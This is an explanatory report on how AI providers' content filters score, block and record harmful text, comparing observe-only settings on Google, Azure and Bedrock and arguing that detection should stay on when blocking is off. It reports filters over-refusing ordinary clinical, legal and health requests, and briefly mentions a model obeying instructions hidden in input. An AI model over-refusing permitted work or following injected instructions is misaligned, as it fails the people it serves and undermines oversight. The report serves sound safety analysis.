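# Keeping Harm Monitoring On When Content Filters Are Turned Off

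## What content filters do and what they record

A content filter is software that checks what people write to an AI model, and what the model writes back, for harmful material such as threats, sexual content or encouragement of self-harm. It scores each piece of text for harm and acts when the score passes a set level, usually by blocking the text. The companies that run AI models supply filters with them. Businesses that build products on those models can often turn the filters down or off, and many have good reasons to. On some platforms, turning the filter off also stops the scoring, so the business can no longer tell what the filter would have caught.

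Most uses of a commercial model involve three parties. The provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, runs the model and offers it to others, directly or through a cloud platform. The deployer is the company or institution that builds a product or internal tool on the model and chooses the filter settings. The end user types the questions and may not know which provider's model the product uses.

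### The path of a request

Suppose a patient types a question into a clinic's chat assistant. The clinic is the deployer. Its software adds instructions and sends the whole text, called the prompt, to the provider. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes what happens next on Azure, its cloud platform. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise harmful content, check the prompt. If they rate it at a severity that the deployer's settings forbid, the request fails and the clinic's software gets an error. Otherwise the model writes a response and the classifiers check that too. A response that fails the check comes back empty or cut short, with a code showing that the filter was the reason. If a product displays the response as the model writes it, the end user may read part of it before the filter stops the rest.

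Microsoft also has a preview feature for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. It can scan what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool sends back.

Filters sometimes fail to run. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request complete unfiltered and puts an error message in the response. If a deployer's software doesn't check for that message, it will count the unchecked response as clean. Coverage, the share of traffic that was actually scored, can therefore drop below 100% even when nobody has changed a setting.

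### Score, threshold, action, record

A content filter has four steps. A classifier scores the text, the filter compares the score with a threshold, the filter acts if the score is too high, and someone may keep a record.

Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the first three for the Gemini models. For each category of harm, the classifier produces two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that the text is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. Google sorts each score into one of four levels, which are negligible, low, medium and high. The two scores can differ. For example, a playground insult is almost certainly harassment but does very little damage.

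In Google's example of a blocked response, the dangerous-content scores were 0.95 for probability (high) and 0.43 for severity (medium). The hate speech scores were 0.11 for probability (negligible) and 0.28 for severity (low). By default, the filter blocks a response when either the probability or the severity score reaches the deployer's threshold. The dangerous-content scores would therefore block this response even at the most lenient setting that blocks anything, while the hate speech scores would block it only at the strictest. The classifier scores the response the same way at either setting. When the filter blocks a response, Google deletes the text but still returns the scores.

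Detection means running the classifier and producing a score, whether or not anyone acts on it. Blocking means stopping or replacing a prompt or response because of its score. *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, also describes an option to mask names and email addresses and let the rest through. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sends some flagged requests to a different model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a biology question, a less capable model answers in place of the one the user chose. Enforcement covers all such actions against content or accounts, up to suspending a customer.

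Safety telemetry is the stored record of detections. For each detection, it includes at least the category, score, time and account, and sometimes the text.

A provider can turn each of these steps on or off separately. Blocking requires a score and a threshold, but a provider can score content without setting a threshold or blocking anything. AWS already sells detection by itself. Its *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an interface that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check, blocks nothing, and leaves the deployer to decide what to do. A setting like this, in which the provider scores content and returns or records the score without blocking, is an observe-only mode. A filter can also block content without recording anything. Ending both blocking and scoring with one switch is therefore a product design choice, and Google offers deployers one setting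 that ends both and another that ends only blocking.

The choice of what to keep is hard to undo, because a deployer can run a classifier later only on text it has saved. If it kept neither text nor scores, it has no data to review.

### Refusals that come from the model itself

Even without a filter, models decline some requests because providers train them to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three defences for Fable 5, which are training the model to decline dangerous requests, running classifiers during the conversation, and later analysing patterns of misuse. Only the classifiers are content filters as this report uses the term. Google likewise describes its filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour.

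A deployer that turns the filter off therefore still has a model that refuses some requests. Google's *Safety settings* cites the model's "inherent safety" as the reason the adjustable filters are off by default. Deployers also cannot turn off some filters, such as the ones Google runs against child sexual abuse material.

Trained refusals can prevent harm, but they are close to useless for counting it. A refusal is ordinary text that ends normally and carries no harm score, so someone would have to read it or run a classifier on it to know that the model had refused. When the model answers a request it should have refused, that response looks ordinary too.

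### Two sets of records

Safety telemetry can sit with the deployer or with the provider, and the difference matters for almost every argument about turning filters off.

The deployer's telemetry consists of the scores and codes returned with each response, if its software saves them. A product can instead read the code, show the end user an apology and save nothing. Microsoft does not store prompts or responses for content filtering, so a deployer that wants to review what its filter caught should keep its own copy.

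Most of the provider's telemetry comes from abuse monitoring, in which the provider searches a customer's traffic for misuse. This is separate from the filter the deployer configures. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. They are kept for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. Microsoft runs algorithms over traffic to find signs of recurring abuse. When it finds them, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review, first by AI models and then, if necessary, by people. The reviewers can confirm or correct the classifier's output, so their decisions are more reliable than a raw score.

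Customers can ask a provider not to store their prompts or responses after processing them. Under this agreement, called zero data retention, OpenAI leaves an approved customer's content out of its abuse monitoring logs, with some exceptions. Microsoft has a comparable arrangement that stops storage and human review, although automated review may continue while the text is being processed. Providers therefore already use detection that doesn't require stored text.

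When turning off a filter also stops the scores, the deployer loses its own telemetry. The provider's abuse monitoring may continue, but it is a poor substitute. Microsoft designed its system to find recurring behaviour that may violate the terms of service. If a clinic's assistant gives one suicidal patient a terrible answer, that is not recurring behaviour, and there is little reason to expect abuse monitoring to detect it. The clinic also knows things the provider does not, such as that the person typing was a patient. The provider can find the same failure across many customers' products, while each deployer sees only its own, but deployers may benefit little from this. Under Microsoft's rules, one way a customer can learn of a finding is by having its access limited.

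### Why deployers turn blocking off

The best documented case comes from Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, a London hospital group. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a patient's notes and drafts the summary the patient takes home. The tool used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on Azure in a secure environment, with names and dates removed from the notes. The default filter classified language in the clinical notes as violent and blocked the prompts, so the team replaced it with a custom configuration. In the final test, resident physicians were willing to sign eight of the nine summaries, five of them after minor changes.

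Hospital notes describe injuries because people come to hospital injured, and nobody had misused the tool. Carenzo and colleagues describe their fix only as a custom configuration, which could mean a higher threshold for blocking or no blocking at all. A physician using the tool would notice no difference between the two, but they could leave very different records.

Other medical users have had the same problem. An earlier paper, *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, ran 200 emergency department notes through GPT-4 on Azure and got no usable answer for three of them because of the filter. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, describes a transcription tool for psychiatrists that the self-harm filter kept blocking. One phrase that triggered the filter was "no self-injury intentions", which a psychiatrist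 writes when the patient is not in danger. A Microsoft moderator replied that the system cannot inherently tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent.

Violence filters cause a similar problem in insurance and legal work. JDA (2026), another user of the forum, reported that the violence filter stopped a forensic engineering firm from searching its own files on forklift accidents, which use the same language as court records and insurance claims. Fiction writers include violence deliberately, and Google names video game dialogue as a case where a developer may reasonably allow more dangerous content. A company that uses a model for content moderation has to give it abusive posts to sort from harmless ones, and Google advises such customers to turn Gemini's safety filters off so that they do not interfere.

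Security testers look for holes in software so that the owner can close them, and their requests resemble an attacker's. On Fable 5, Anthropic blocks requests to find vulnerabilities even though their purpose may be defensive, along with some requests that it considers probably benign. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners doing defensive work. Not every customer qualifies for reduced protection. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a start-up handling sensitive material that asked Microsoft for looser filters. Microsoft refused, and its only explanation was the word "Unmanaged", which referred to the start-up's status as a customer.

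How often filters stop harmless requests depends heavily on how the provider tunes them. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) put 500 health questions from a public benchmark to Fable 5 in the week of its launch in June 2026. The classifier diverted 243 of them (48.6%) to another model, including 32 of the 36 questions about cancer, such as "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" Nobody independently checked that all 500 questions were harmless. The study also did not record whether the other model answered, so the figure measures how often the classifier fired, not how many questions went unanswered. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests.

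Better classifiers will solve part of the problem. A good enough classifier would give a discharge note a low score, because the note is not a threat. But the moderator's queue does contain hate speech, and the crime novel does contain a stabbing. The classifier is right about both, and the deployer still has no use for the block. A record of scores at the hospital would be full of false alarms, at least with the classifier of the time. At the moderation company, the record would be accurate but would mostly describe what strangers had posted online. In both cases the block stopped the work, and logging scores without blocking would not have delayed any discharge summaries.

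Should scoring and recording also stop when a deployer turns off blocking? Evidence from drug and device safety is relevant because regulators there also have to monitor products already on the market, whose harms doctors and patients see first. Researchers in that field have spent decades measuring how often people who see a harm fail to report it.

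## What each platform's filter settings switch off

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all let a deployer receive harm scores without blocking anything. They also let a deployer run a model with no scoring from the filter, which is often easier to get. On Google Cloud, no scoring is the default for current Gemini models, while Google restricts the setting that returns scores without blocking. On Azure, a deployer needs Microsoft's approval for either option. On Bedrock, AWS's model service, there is no guardrail scoring until the deployer sets up a guardrail.

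A filter has to score content before it can block it, so the table compares only the settings that block nothing. Microsoft and Amazon call a set of filter rules a guardrail, and Microsoft uses "annotate" to mean scoring without blocking. Google appears twice because it offers Gemini through both Google Cloud and a separate service, the Gemini Developer API. The last column covers the provider's abuse monitoring.

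| Platform and setting (date of documentation) | Does the filter score content? | Does the deployer get scores? | What the provider may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, OFF (July 2026) | No | No | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days, with exemptions |
| Google Cloud, BLOCK_NONE (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | The same |
| Gemini Developer API, Off (October 2026) | No | No | Prompts, context and responses for 55 days |
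| Azure, Off (June 2026) | No | No | Flagged prompts and responses, with exemptions |
| Azure, annotate (June 2026) | Yes | Yes | The same |
| Bedrock, no guardrail (undated) | No | No | Depends on AWS's separate abuse detection |
| Bedrock, detect mode (undated) | Yes | Yes | The same |

### Turning the scoring off

Google's OFF setting stops both blocking and scoring for a category of harm, according to *Understand and configure safety settings* (October 2026), a guide for developers who use Google's Firebase app-building tools. Each category has its own setting, so a hospital could set dangerous content to OFF and still receive hate speech scores.

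On Google Cloud, OFF has been the default since Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a deployer that never opened the safety settings has no scores and could easily miss this. Google's Cloud documentation describes the web console's Off option only as removing automated blocking and doesn't mention scores. One of the code samples on the same page still labels blocking at medium and above as the default, so a developer who read only that sample would think the filter was on.

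Azure's Off setting has the same effect. As of June 2026, Microsoft describes it as disabling detection for the chosen risk. Its older page, *Configure content filters* (December 2025), describes a "No filters" setting that lets content through whatever severity the classifier detects. That implies the classifier still runs, but the newer wording rules this out.

Few Azure customers can choose Off, because Microsoft considers requests only from customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme. In December 2025, Microsoft added that nobody could currently become a managed customer. The start-up whose request for looser filters came back marked "Unmanaged" was probably ineligible, regardless of its product's merits.

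Guardrails on Amazon Bedrock are opt-in, so deployers don't need a setting to switch them off. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a guardrail evaluates prompts and responses if the deployer uses one with the request. A deployer that never creates a guardrail gets no guardrail scores.

Speed is one reason a deployer might want no scoring at all. Microsoft estimates that a guardrail adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it checks text. An ordinary chat request has two such points, the prompt and the response. An agent that uses one tool can have four, adding 0.2 to 0.4 seconds in total. Users of a voice assistant might notice that delay, though someone waiting for a discharge summary wouldn't.

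### Scores without blocking

Google's observe-only setting, BLOCK_NONE, turns off blocking but keeps scoring. In its Firebase guide, Google recommends it to developers who already have their own moderation system. Google mentions no restriction there, but in its Cloud documentation it calls BLOCK_NONE a restricted field that isn't available to all users for released models. This is backwards for harm monitoring, because every Cloud customer can turn off blocking and scoring together, but some can't turn off blocking alone.

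On the Gemini Developer API, what the filter settings switch off depends on which interface a deployer uses. Google's October 2026 guide to its Interactions API lists Off and three levels of blocking, with no equivalent of BLOCK_NONE. If the filter blocks something, the deployer's software gets an error code with the reason. The guide describes no setting at which the software gets safety ratings. Under an older interface, which Google still documented in November 2025, responses included them. A deployer that switched interfaces for reasons unrelated to safety could therefore lose its safety ratings.

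Google Cloud gives deployers numerical scores for probability and severity, while the Developer API, according to Google's Firebase guide, gives only one of four probability levels. A Cloud customer could, for example, count every response with a probability score above 0.6, while a Developer API customer can only count those rated "medium" or "high".

Scores from one model version are at least comparable over time, because Google does not update the configurable filter for a version it has already released. If high scores become more common while the deployer stays on that version, the cause must be the traffic or the deployer's own changes. After an upgrade, a change in the filter could also be the cause.

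Microsoft's annotate setting returns less detail than Google Cloud does. According to Microsoft's setup guide, the deployer receives a severity level (safe, low, medium or high) for each category and is told whether the filter removed the text. The prompt and the response have separate results.

According to Microsoft's December 2025 page, customers need approval to turn off the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They need the same approval to switch those filters to annotate, which would let them stop blocking content but keep counting it. The rules are looser for some optional classifiers. For example, any customer can use annotate for the classifier that looks for attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules.

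Azure customers without approval can still get much of what annotate offers. Microsoft lets any customer set the threshold so that the filter blocks only high-severity content. Text rated low or medium then passes with its severity attached. For a hospital or an insurer, this might let through most of the violent language in ordinary records, because little of it should be rated high. The filter would still block the few records with that rating.

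Anyone changing these thresholds should test them on real text, because the labels on the newer Microsoft pages appear to be reversed. Those pages call the threshold that flags everything from low severity upwards the "least restrictive" and the one that flags only severe content the "most restrictive", but the December page describes filtering from low severity upwards as the strictest configuration. A deployer that trusted the newer labels could tighten its filter while trying to loosen it.

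Amazon's observe-only setting is called detect mode. The guardrail takes no action but returns what it found in the trace, a technical record included with the response. In AWS's example, the deployer has set the violence filter's strength to high, so even a low-confidence detection would normally block the text. In detect mode, the guardrail detects violence with low confidence and takes no action. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes this kind of confidence rating for six categories.

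AWS presents detect mode as a way to test a guardrail. A deployer tries different strengths on real traffic, looks for false alarms, adjusts the settings and then turns blocking on. A deployer could also leave detect mode running for years and would have safety telemetry for as long as it saved the traces, but the documentation gives little reason to do this. If the test shows too many false alarms and the deployer gives up on blocking, the obvious next step is to remove the guardrail, which also stops the scoring.

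A deployer that cannot get an observe-only setting can pay for a separate scanner. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes two. Model Armor screens prompts and responses, including for models on other companies' clouds. The other is a second call to a small, cheap Gemini model with instructions to judge whether the text is safe. Google warns that both add cost and delay. On Bedrock, AWS lets deployers send text to a guardrail without calling a model. With any of these, a deployer can turn the built-in filter OFF and still keep scores, but it has to build the connection itself and the scores won't match the built-in filter's.

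### Agents and individual requests

On Azure, when a deployer gives an agent its own guardrail, that guardrail fully replaces the model's. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail checks prompts and responses for violence. The agent's guardrail does the same but has no violence control for tools, so it checks the user's question and the final answer but not what the agent sends to a tool or what the tool returns. Someone who saw violence detection switched on in the settings could easily assume that it covered everything the agent did.

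Annotate was also unavailable for agents in June 2026, when Microsoft's agent guardrails were still in preview. An agent's guardrail could either block a risk at some threshold or not detect it at all. This would have mattered to the forensic engineering firm that could not search its own forklift accident files, because the violence filter kept stopping an agent. JDA, who posted about the problem, asked how to apply for modified filtering. The firm could have raised the blocking threshold without approval or turned violence detection off with it, but neither option would have let it keep the scores while blocking nothing.

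Microsoft also lets a deployer's software name a guardrail for each request, overriding the usual one. An insurer could use this to send claims files through a guardrail that only annotates and customer chats through one that blocks. But a programmer can also turn off scoring for one feature without changing the settings that a manager would check. To know what share of its requests were scored, a deployer has to count how many went through each guardrail.

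A guardrail can miss harmful content even when it is on. In a chat, Azure checks the latest user message for the four main harms, but not a claims file that the deployer's software puts in the system instructions. Microsoft has trained and tested its text classifiers for those harms in eight languages, and it warns that accuracy may vary in others.

### What the provider may still see

Google Cloud's abuse monitoring has its own rules. As of November 2026, Google runs automated classifiers to find possible breaches of its policies. If they detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and its employees may read the flagged ones. For ordinary Gemini models, the rule covers prompts and does not mention responses, so if the model gave a dangerous answer to an innocent question, the log would contain at most the question.

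For the Gemini Developer API, Google stores prompts, any added context and responses for 55 days to detect misuse. Its automated systems scan for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, which are also the four main categories of the adjustable filters.

Neither of Google's monitoring pages mentions the deployer's filter settings, but monitoring very probably continues when filters are set to OFF. OFF is the default for current models, so if it also stopped monitoring, Google would monitor only the minority of customers who had turned a filter on. That would make little sense for a system meant to catch people who break the rules.

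It is less clear whether monitoring produces the same scores as the filter. In August 2026, Google's monitoring page linked to the safety filter documentation for details of how its classifiers work, which suggests the two are closely related. The November version no longer has the link. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (April 2025) also lists "safety filter triggers" among the usage details that Google collects from paying customers. A filter that is off presumably triggers nothing, so that record would be empty. Under OFF, Google may therefore know that a customer's traffic looks suspicious without having the ratings that BLOCK_NONE would produce.

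Google Cloud customers who have signed a Master Agreement, instead of accepting the standard online terms, are exempt by default from prompt logging for ordinary Gemini models. In August, Google also offered other customers a form to request an opt-out, but the November page does not include it. A large company with a Master Agreement and the default filter setting may have no scores of its own, and Google may not have stored its prompts.

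Google keeps more data from use of the most capable models, whatever the filter settings. It logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when Cloud customers use Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models or OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, unless the model's provider has approved zero data retention. The same rule covers other recent Claude models only when customers use them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Google may also log prompts and responses for its own Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) model. Judging by the names, these last two arrangements are for customers with looser limits on security work, and if so, the reduced blocking is the reason for the extra logging.

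Microsoft has separate request forms for changing the guardrail and changing abuse monitoring, so a customer can get one change without the other. Some advanced models have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off. A hospital might well apply for both changes, since it needs to process violent language and does not want Microsoft to store patient data. If it then set the filter to Off instead of annotate, neither the hospital nor Microsoft would have a lasting record of what the filter would have caught.

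Customers can check in the Azure portal whether Microsoft stores their text for abuse monitoring. If Microsoft has turned that storage off, the technical description of the customer's resource includes an entry called ContentLogging with the value "false". If storage is on, the entry does not appear. ContentLogging is unrelated to the guardrail, so an auditor who finds it set to "false" knows that Microsoft isn't storing prompts for human review, but not whether the filter is scoring them.

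Microsoft's automated review may continue even when storage is off. If the review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access and may ask the customer to accept human review again to avoid further limits.

Microsoft doesn't document whether abuse monitoring still classifies traffic when the guardrail is off. It says it monitors for abuse in addition to filtering content, and its abuse monitoring page refers to content flagged "through content classification", but neither explains whether that classification is separate or reuses the guardrail's results. If it is separate, Off removes only the deployer's scores; otherwise, Off also removes information that Microsoft uses to find abuse. Separate classification seems more likely, because Microsoft would otherwise be reducing its own oversight of the customers it had allowed to remove their filters. But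 a deployer shouldn't rely on that without asking Microsoft.

Amazon also runs abuse detection on Bedrock, separately from guardrails. AWS's page on detect mode describes only what the deployer receives, not what Amazon records.

### Filters that stay on

Google runs some filters whatever the deployer chooses. On every request, it checks for child sexual abuse material and blocks it. It also blocks responses that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as bank account numbers or national identity numbers. Each block comes with a code that gives the reason, so a deployer that has set every configurable filter to OFF can still count both kinds. An insurer may see the personal data code quite often, because its documents contain many account numbers.

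Google also applies one such filter to the Anthropic models it hosts. According to Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a Google classifier checks images in requests to those models for child sexual abuse material. It is separate from Anthropic's own filters and does not check the models' responses.

On Azure, most customers can change the thresholds of the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but only customers that Microsoft manages and has approved can remove some of them. Customers cannot choose a different guardrail for a single request if it includes images, so Azure uses the default one. Microsoft's guardrails do not cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. A deployer that transcribes calls with Whisper therefore gets no scores until it sends the transcript to another model or scanner.

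### One insurance claim under each setting

Suppose an insurer uses a model to read claims and draft replies. A shop worker claims for injuries from a robbery and describes in detail how the robber hit him with a hammer. The model drafts a letter implying that he brought the attack on himself by being slow to open the till. The prompt is violent but harmless, and it is the response that the insurer would want to know about.

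On Microsoft's scale, a personal account of violence is low severity and a graphic depiction is medium. Suppose the classifier rates this claim medium. If it works as described, it would rate the letter medium too, because that level also includes text that blames the victim.

At Azure's default setting, which blocks content rated medium or higher, the claim never reaches the model. The insurer knows that the violence filter stopped it, and an employee has to write the letter. If the insurer sets the filter to block only high-severity content, the model writes the bad letter, and the insurer receives medium ratings for both the claim and the letter. Annotate gives the same result for this claim and would differ only for a claim rated high. With Off, the insurer gets the letter without ratings, as it would for a claim that involved no violence.

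Microsoft may know very little about this, because one bad letter is not recurring abuse. An insurer that sends hundreds of claims describing violence each week might look more suspicious, and Microsoft could then select a sample for review.

The same claim is harder to classify on Google Cloud because Gemini's adjustable filters have no category for violence, though the letter might count as harassment. Google's documentation is also inconsistent about whether the filter would score the claim. The overview of Google's safety tools says the adjustable filters apply only to responses, while the Firebase guide says they evaluate prompts as well.

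Suppose the letter gets a low probability score and a high severity score, a combination that Google associates with medical and historical discussions of violence. Under the most lenient blocking threshold, the outcome depends on whether the insurer set it in the API or the web console. The API by default blocks text if either score is high enough, so it would stop the letter. The console uses only the probability score, so it would let the letter through. With BLOCK_NONE, the insurer gets the letter and both scores, while with OFF it gets the letter without the scores.

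If Google's abuse classifiers flagged the claim, Google could keep it in a log for up to 90 days, unless the insurer had a Master Agreement. The log would not include the letter. On the Developer API, Google would keep both the claim and the letter for 55 days.

On Bedrock, an insurer with no guardrail gets only the letter. With a guardrail in detect mode, it also gets a trace that lists any violence the guardrail found, with a confidence level and a note that the guardrail took no action. With blocking set to the highest strength, one low-confidence detection in the claim would stop the request.

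Four months later, the shop worker complains, and the insurer wants to know how many other claimants received letters like his. If it used annotate on Azure and saved the results, it can have someone read the responses rated medium or higher for violence. Azure reports prompts and responses separately, so the ratings on the claims won't be mixed in with those on the letters. If the insurer used Off, it has to run a classifier over every letter it sent, provided it kept them. If it used Gemini, the copies Google stored for abuse monitoring will have expired by then, and Google kept them only to enforce its own policies.

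## The argument for keeping detection when blocking is off

The case for leaving detection on when a deployer turns blocking off has five premises:

1. The usual reasons for turning off blocking are not reasons for turning off detection.
2. Unblocked traffic contains harms worth knowing about.
3. Most of those harms would otherwise go unseen.
4. Someone can use the knowledge without blocking each request.
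5. The costs of detection can be kept below its benefits.

Only evidence can show how much harm unblocked traffic contains, how much of it people would notice anyway, and what detection costs. Whether a reason for not blocking is also a reason for not scoring is mostly a matter of logic, although it takes evidence to know which reasons deployers usually have. Whether people actually use the scores is also an empirical question. Possible uses are easy to think of, but the record of older software is discouraging. If nobody reads the scores, they have no benefit and don't justify even a small cost.

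### Reasons for turning off blocking

In the documented cases, deployers mostly wanted blocking off because it was stopping harmless work. Pierre-Yves (2025), in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, reports that the filter blocked a chatbot's instruction to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or informal French word for "you". 9 Spl (2023), in *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering*, had the same trouble with survey answers and asked to opt out because the prompts came from the company, not end users. Both complaints were about failed requests, so a filter that scored the text but let it through would have solved both problems.

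Some deployers turn off blocking for reasons that also count against detection. Scoring takes time, which matters in a voice assistant, and a law firm may not want anyone to store a record of what its clients said. Keeping detection on for these deployers is justified only if its benefits outweigh their objections.

A deployer might also argue that monitoring is just delayed enforcement. Microsoft may suspend a customer after finding abuse, which would stop the whole product, whereas a block stops only one request. A moderation firm sends abusive posts to the model all day, so its traffic would look like recurring abuse to anyone who didn't know its business. If leaving detection on makes a suspension more likely, a deployer that wants to avoid interruptions has a reason to turn off detection as well as blocking.

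Keeping detection on could get a deployer suspended only if the provider sees the scores. Turning the filter off doesn't remove the risk of suspension, because the provider's abuse monitoring probably continues. If the provider objected, a deployer with its own scores could show that the high ones came from the posts it was sorting, not from the model's answers.

The objection is much stronger when the provider sees the scores too. A provider that has approved a customer for unblocked violent content could promise not to suspend it over violence scores alone, and I think it should have to. But it couldn't reasonably promise to ignore everything. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT user who had broken its rules. OpenAI banned the account after human review but did not tell the police because it had not identified credible and imminent planning, its vice president of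 global policy explained in a letter to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). In February 2026, the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026). Any provider that detects a possible threat to life will now face demands to act on it.

### What a high score means

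There is little direct evidence about harm in unblocked traffic, partly because deployers that turned off scoring have no scores to publish. Where scores exist, they measure how closely a text resembles the harmful examples in the classifier's training data, not whether the text causes harm. The psychiatrist's note about "no self-injury intentions" set off a filter although the patient was safe. A polite answer that recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine could score close to zero.

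Scores are still useful for deciding what to read. A person who reads fifty high-scoring responses will usually find more problems than one who reads fifty at random, even though most high scores may be false alarms when harm is rare. Reading some low-scoring responses as well can show some of what the classifier misses.

The reader should look for different things depending on the deployer. Suppose four companies choose the same observe-only setting, save the scores, and each find 200 high ones.

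At a moderation firm, 200 high scores on prompts mean that people posted 200 abusive things, which is expected because customers hire the firm to review such posts. The employee responsible for the quality of the firm's decisions should read the posts that the classifier scored high and the model labelled harmless, because one of the two is wrong. A high score on a response is more surprising, since the model's answer should be a short label. It could mean that the model repeated the abuse or obeyed an instruction hidden in a post.

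At a crisis service, 200 high self-harm scores could come from 200 people in danger, or many could come from people describing how they felt years ago. A counsellor on duty should see each score within minutes, because a weekly report would be too late. High scores on the assistant's responses should also go to whoever is responsible for clinical safety, because a dangerous answer may come from a faulty instruction that will produce the same answer for the next caller. The provider is poorly placed to review these scores, since it doesn't know the callers and its main remedy is to restrict the service they are using.

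On a fiction site, 200 high scores for violence probably mean that people are writing thrillers. Staff don't need to read those drafts, and writers would reasonably object if they did. Self-harm scores deserve more attention, especially if a user has stopped writing about a character and started writing about themselves. A small safety team could review those cases individually but see only daily totals for violence.

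The security testing company needs a different classifier, because Azure's four standard categories don't cover hacking. With a suitable one, 200 high scores in a day mean that the model repeatedly helped someone break into computers. That is a crime unless the owners of those computers agreed to the testing, and the text may look the same either way. The manager who holds the signed permissions can check the targets against them. The provider also has a good reason to see these scores, because anyone who stole a tester's password would get a model with fewer restrictions.

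A provider that ranked these four customers by their number of high scores would learn almost nothing about which was causing harm. It would learn more by comparing each customer with its own past. If the fiction site's self-harm scores triple in the week after it changes its model, someone should find out why.

### Harms that would otherwise go unseen

Without scores, a deployer learns of a harm when somebody complains. Drug-safety researchers have found that most drug harms are never reported. AI products have additional obstacles to reporting. The shop worker who received the insurer's bad letter had no way of knowing that others had received similar ones, and a person whom a chatbot has encouraged to self-harm may be the least likely to write to customer service.

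Detection might not reveal these harms either if deployers avoid it. A company that dislikes scoring could move to a provider that doesn't do it, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. End users can also evade detection. After the Tumbler Ridge shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who came back, but that it had missed the shooter.

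An observe-only mode will do little to catch people who intend harm, because they will often hide. But the hospital, the insurer and the psychiatrist's software company wanted their requests to go through and weren't trying to hide anything. Such deployers have little reason to change providers over scores that only they receive. They would have much more reason to leave if the provider used those scores to suspend accounts, so a provider may have to limit punishment to detect more harm.

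### Recording harm without preventing it

A provider or deployer can act on scores without blocking individual requests. It can correct a faulty instruction, switch to a different model version, warn its staff, contact the people affected or turn blocking back on for one feature. In the insurer's case, reading the high-scoring letters would show that the model tends to blame robbery victims, and one added instruction might fix this.

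Detection without blocking helps later users, but it may do nothing for the person in the conversation that revealed the problem. Some people would say that recording a harm while letting it happen is worse than either blocking it or never looking for it.

A lawsuit against OpenAI shows why detection is worth keeping when blocking is off. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in 2025. According to Tech Policy Press's summary of the complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The family argues that OpenAI could have identified and stopped the dangerous conversations, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported, and wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg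 Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times.

If the family's account is right, the flags did not help their son. But they made it possible to see a pattern that no single message would have shown, and 23 high-confidence flags should have been enough for someone to look. In that account, nobody acted on the flags. Deleting them would not have made the conversations safer. The company would have known less about the conversations, which may have reduced its legal risk but would not have helped its users.

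The objection holds when nobody reads the record. An unread record may even do damage if staff relax because they believe someone is watching. The standard should be higher for a crisis service. If it cannot afford a counsellor to respond to high scores within minutes, it should send callers to a person rather than run an unblocked assistant with a log.

### Do owners read the reports?

Software for operating systems, websites and email has had observe-only modes for years. Researchers have measured how often owners move from observing to blocking. These figures only indirectly measure whether owners read the reports, because an owner can read every report and correctly decide not to block.

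SELinux, a security system that controls what each program on a Linux computer may do, has the clearest distinction between monitoring without blocking and not monitoring at all. In enforcing mode, it blocks forbidden actions. According to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux to permissive mode*, SELinux prints warnings instead of enforcing its rules in permissive mode, and loads no rules at all when disabled.

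SELinux relies on security labels attached to files, and files created while it is disabled don't get any. According to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes*, an owner who wants protection back must first run the computer in permissive mode and relabel the files, or the computer may fail to start. A deployer that turns off a content filter's scoring has a milder form of this problem, because it has no recent scores to help it choose a threshold when it wants to try blocking again. However, Red Hat doesn't recommend permissive mode for computers in everyday use, and its *SELinux States and Modes* describes the mode as an aid to developing rules. SELinux also lets owners make one part of the system permissive while the rest stays in enforcing mode, which is often better than making the whole system permissive.

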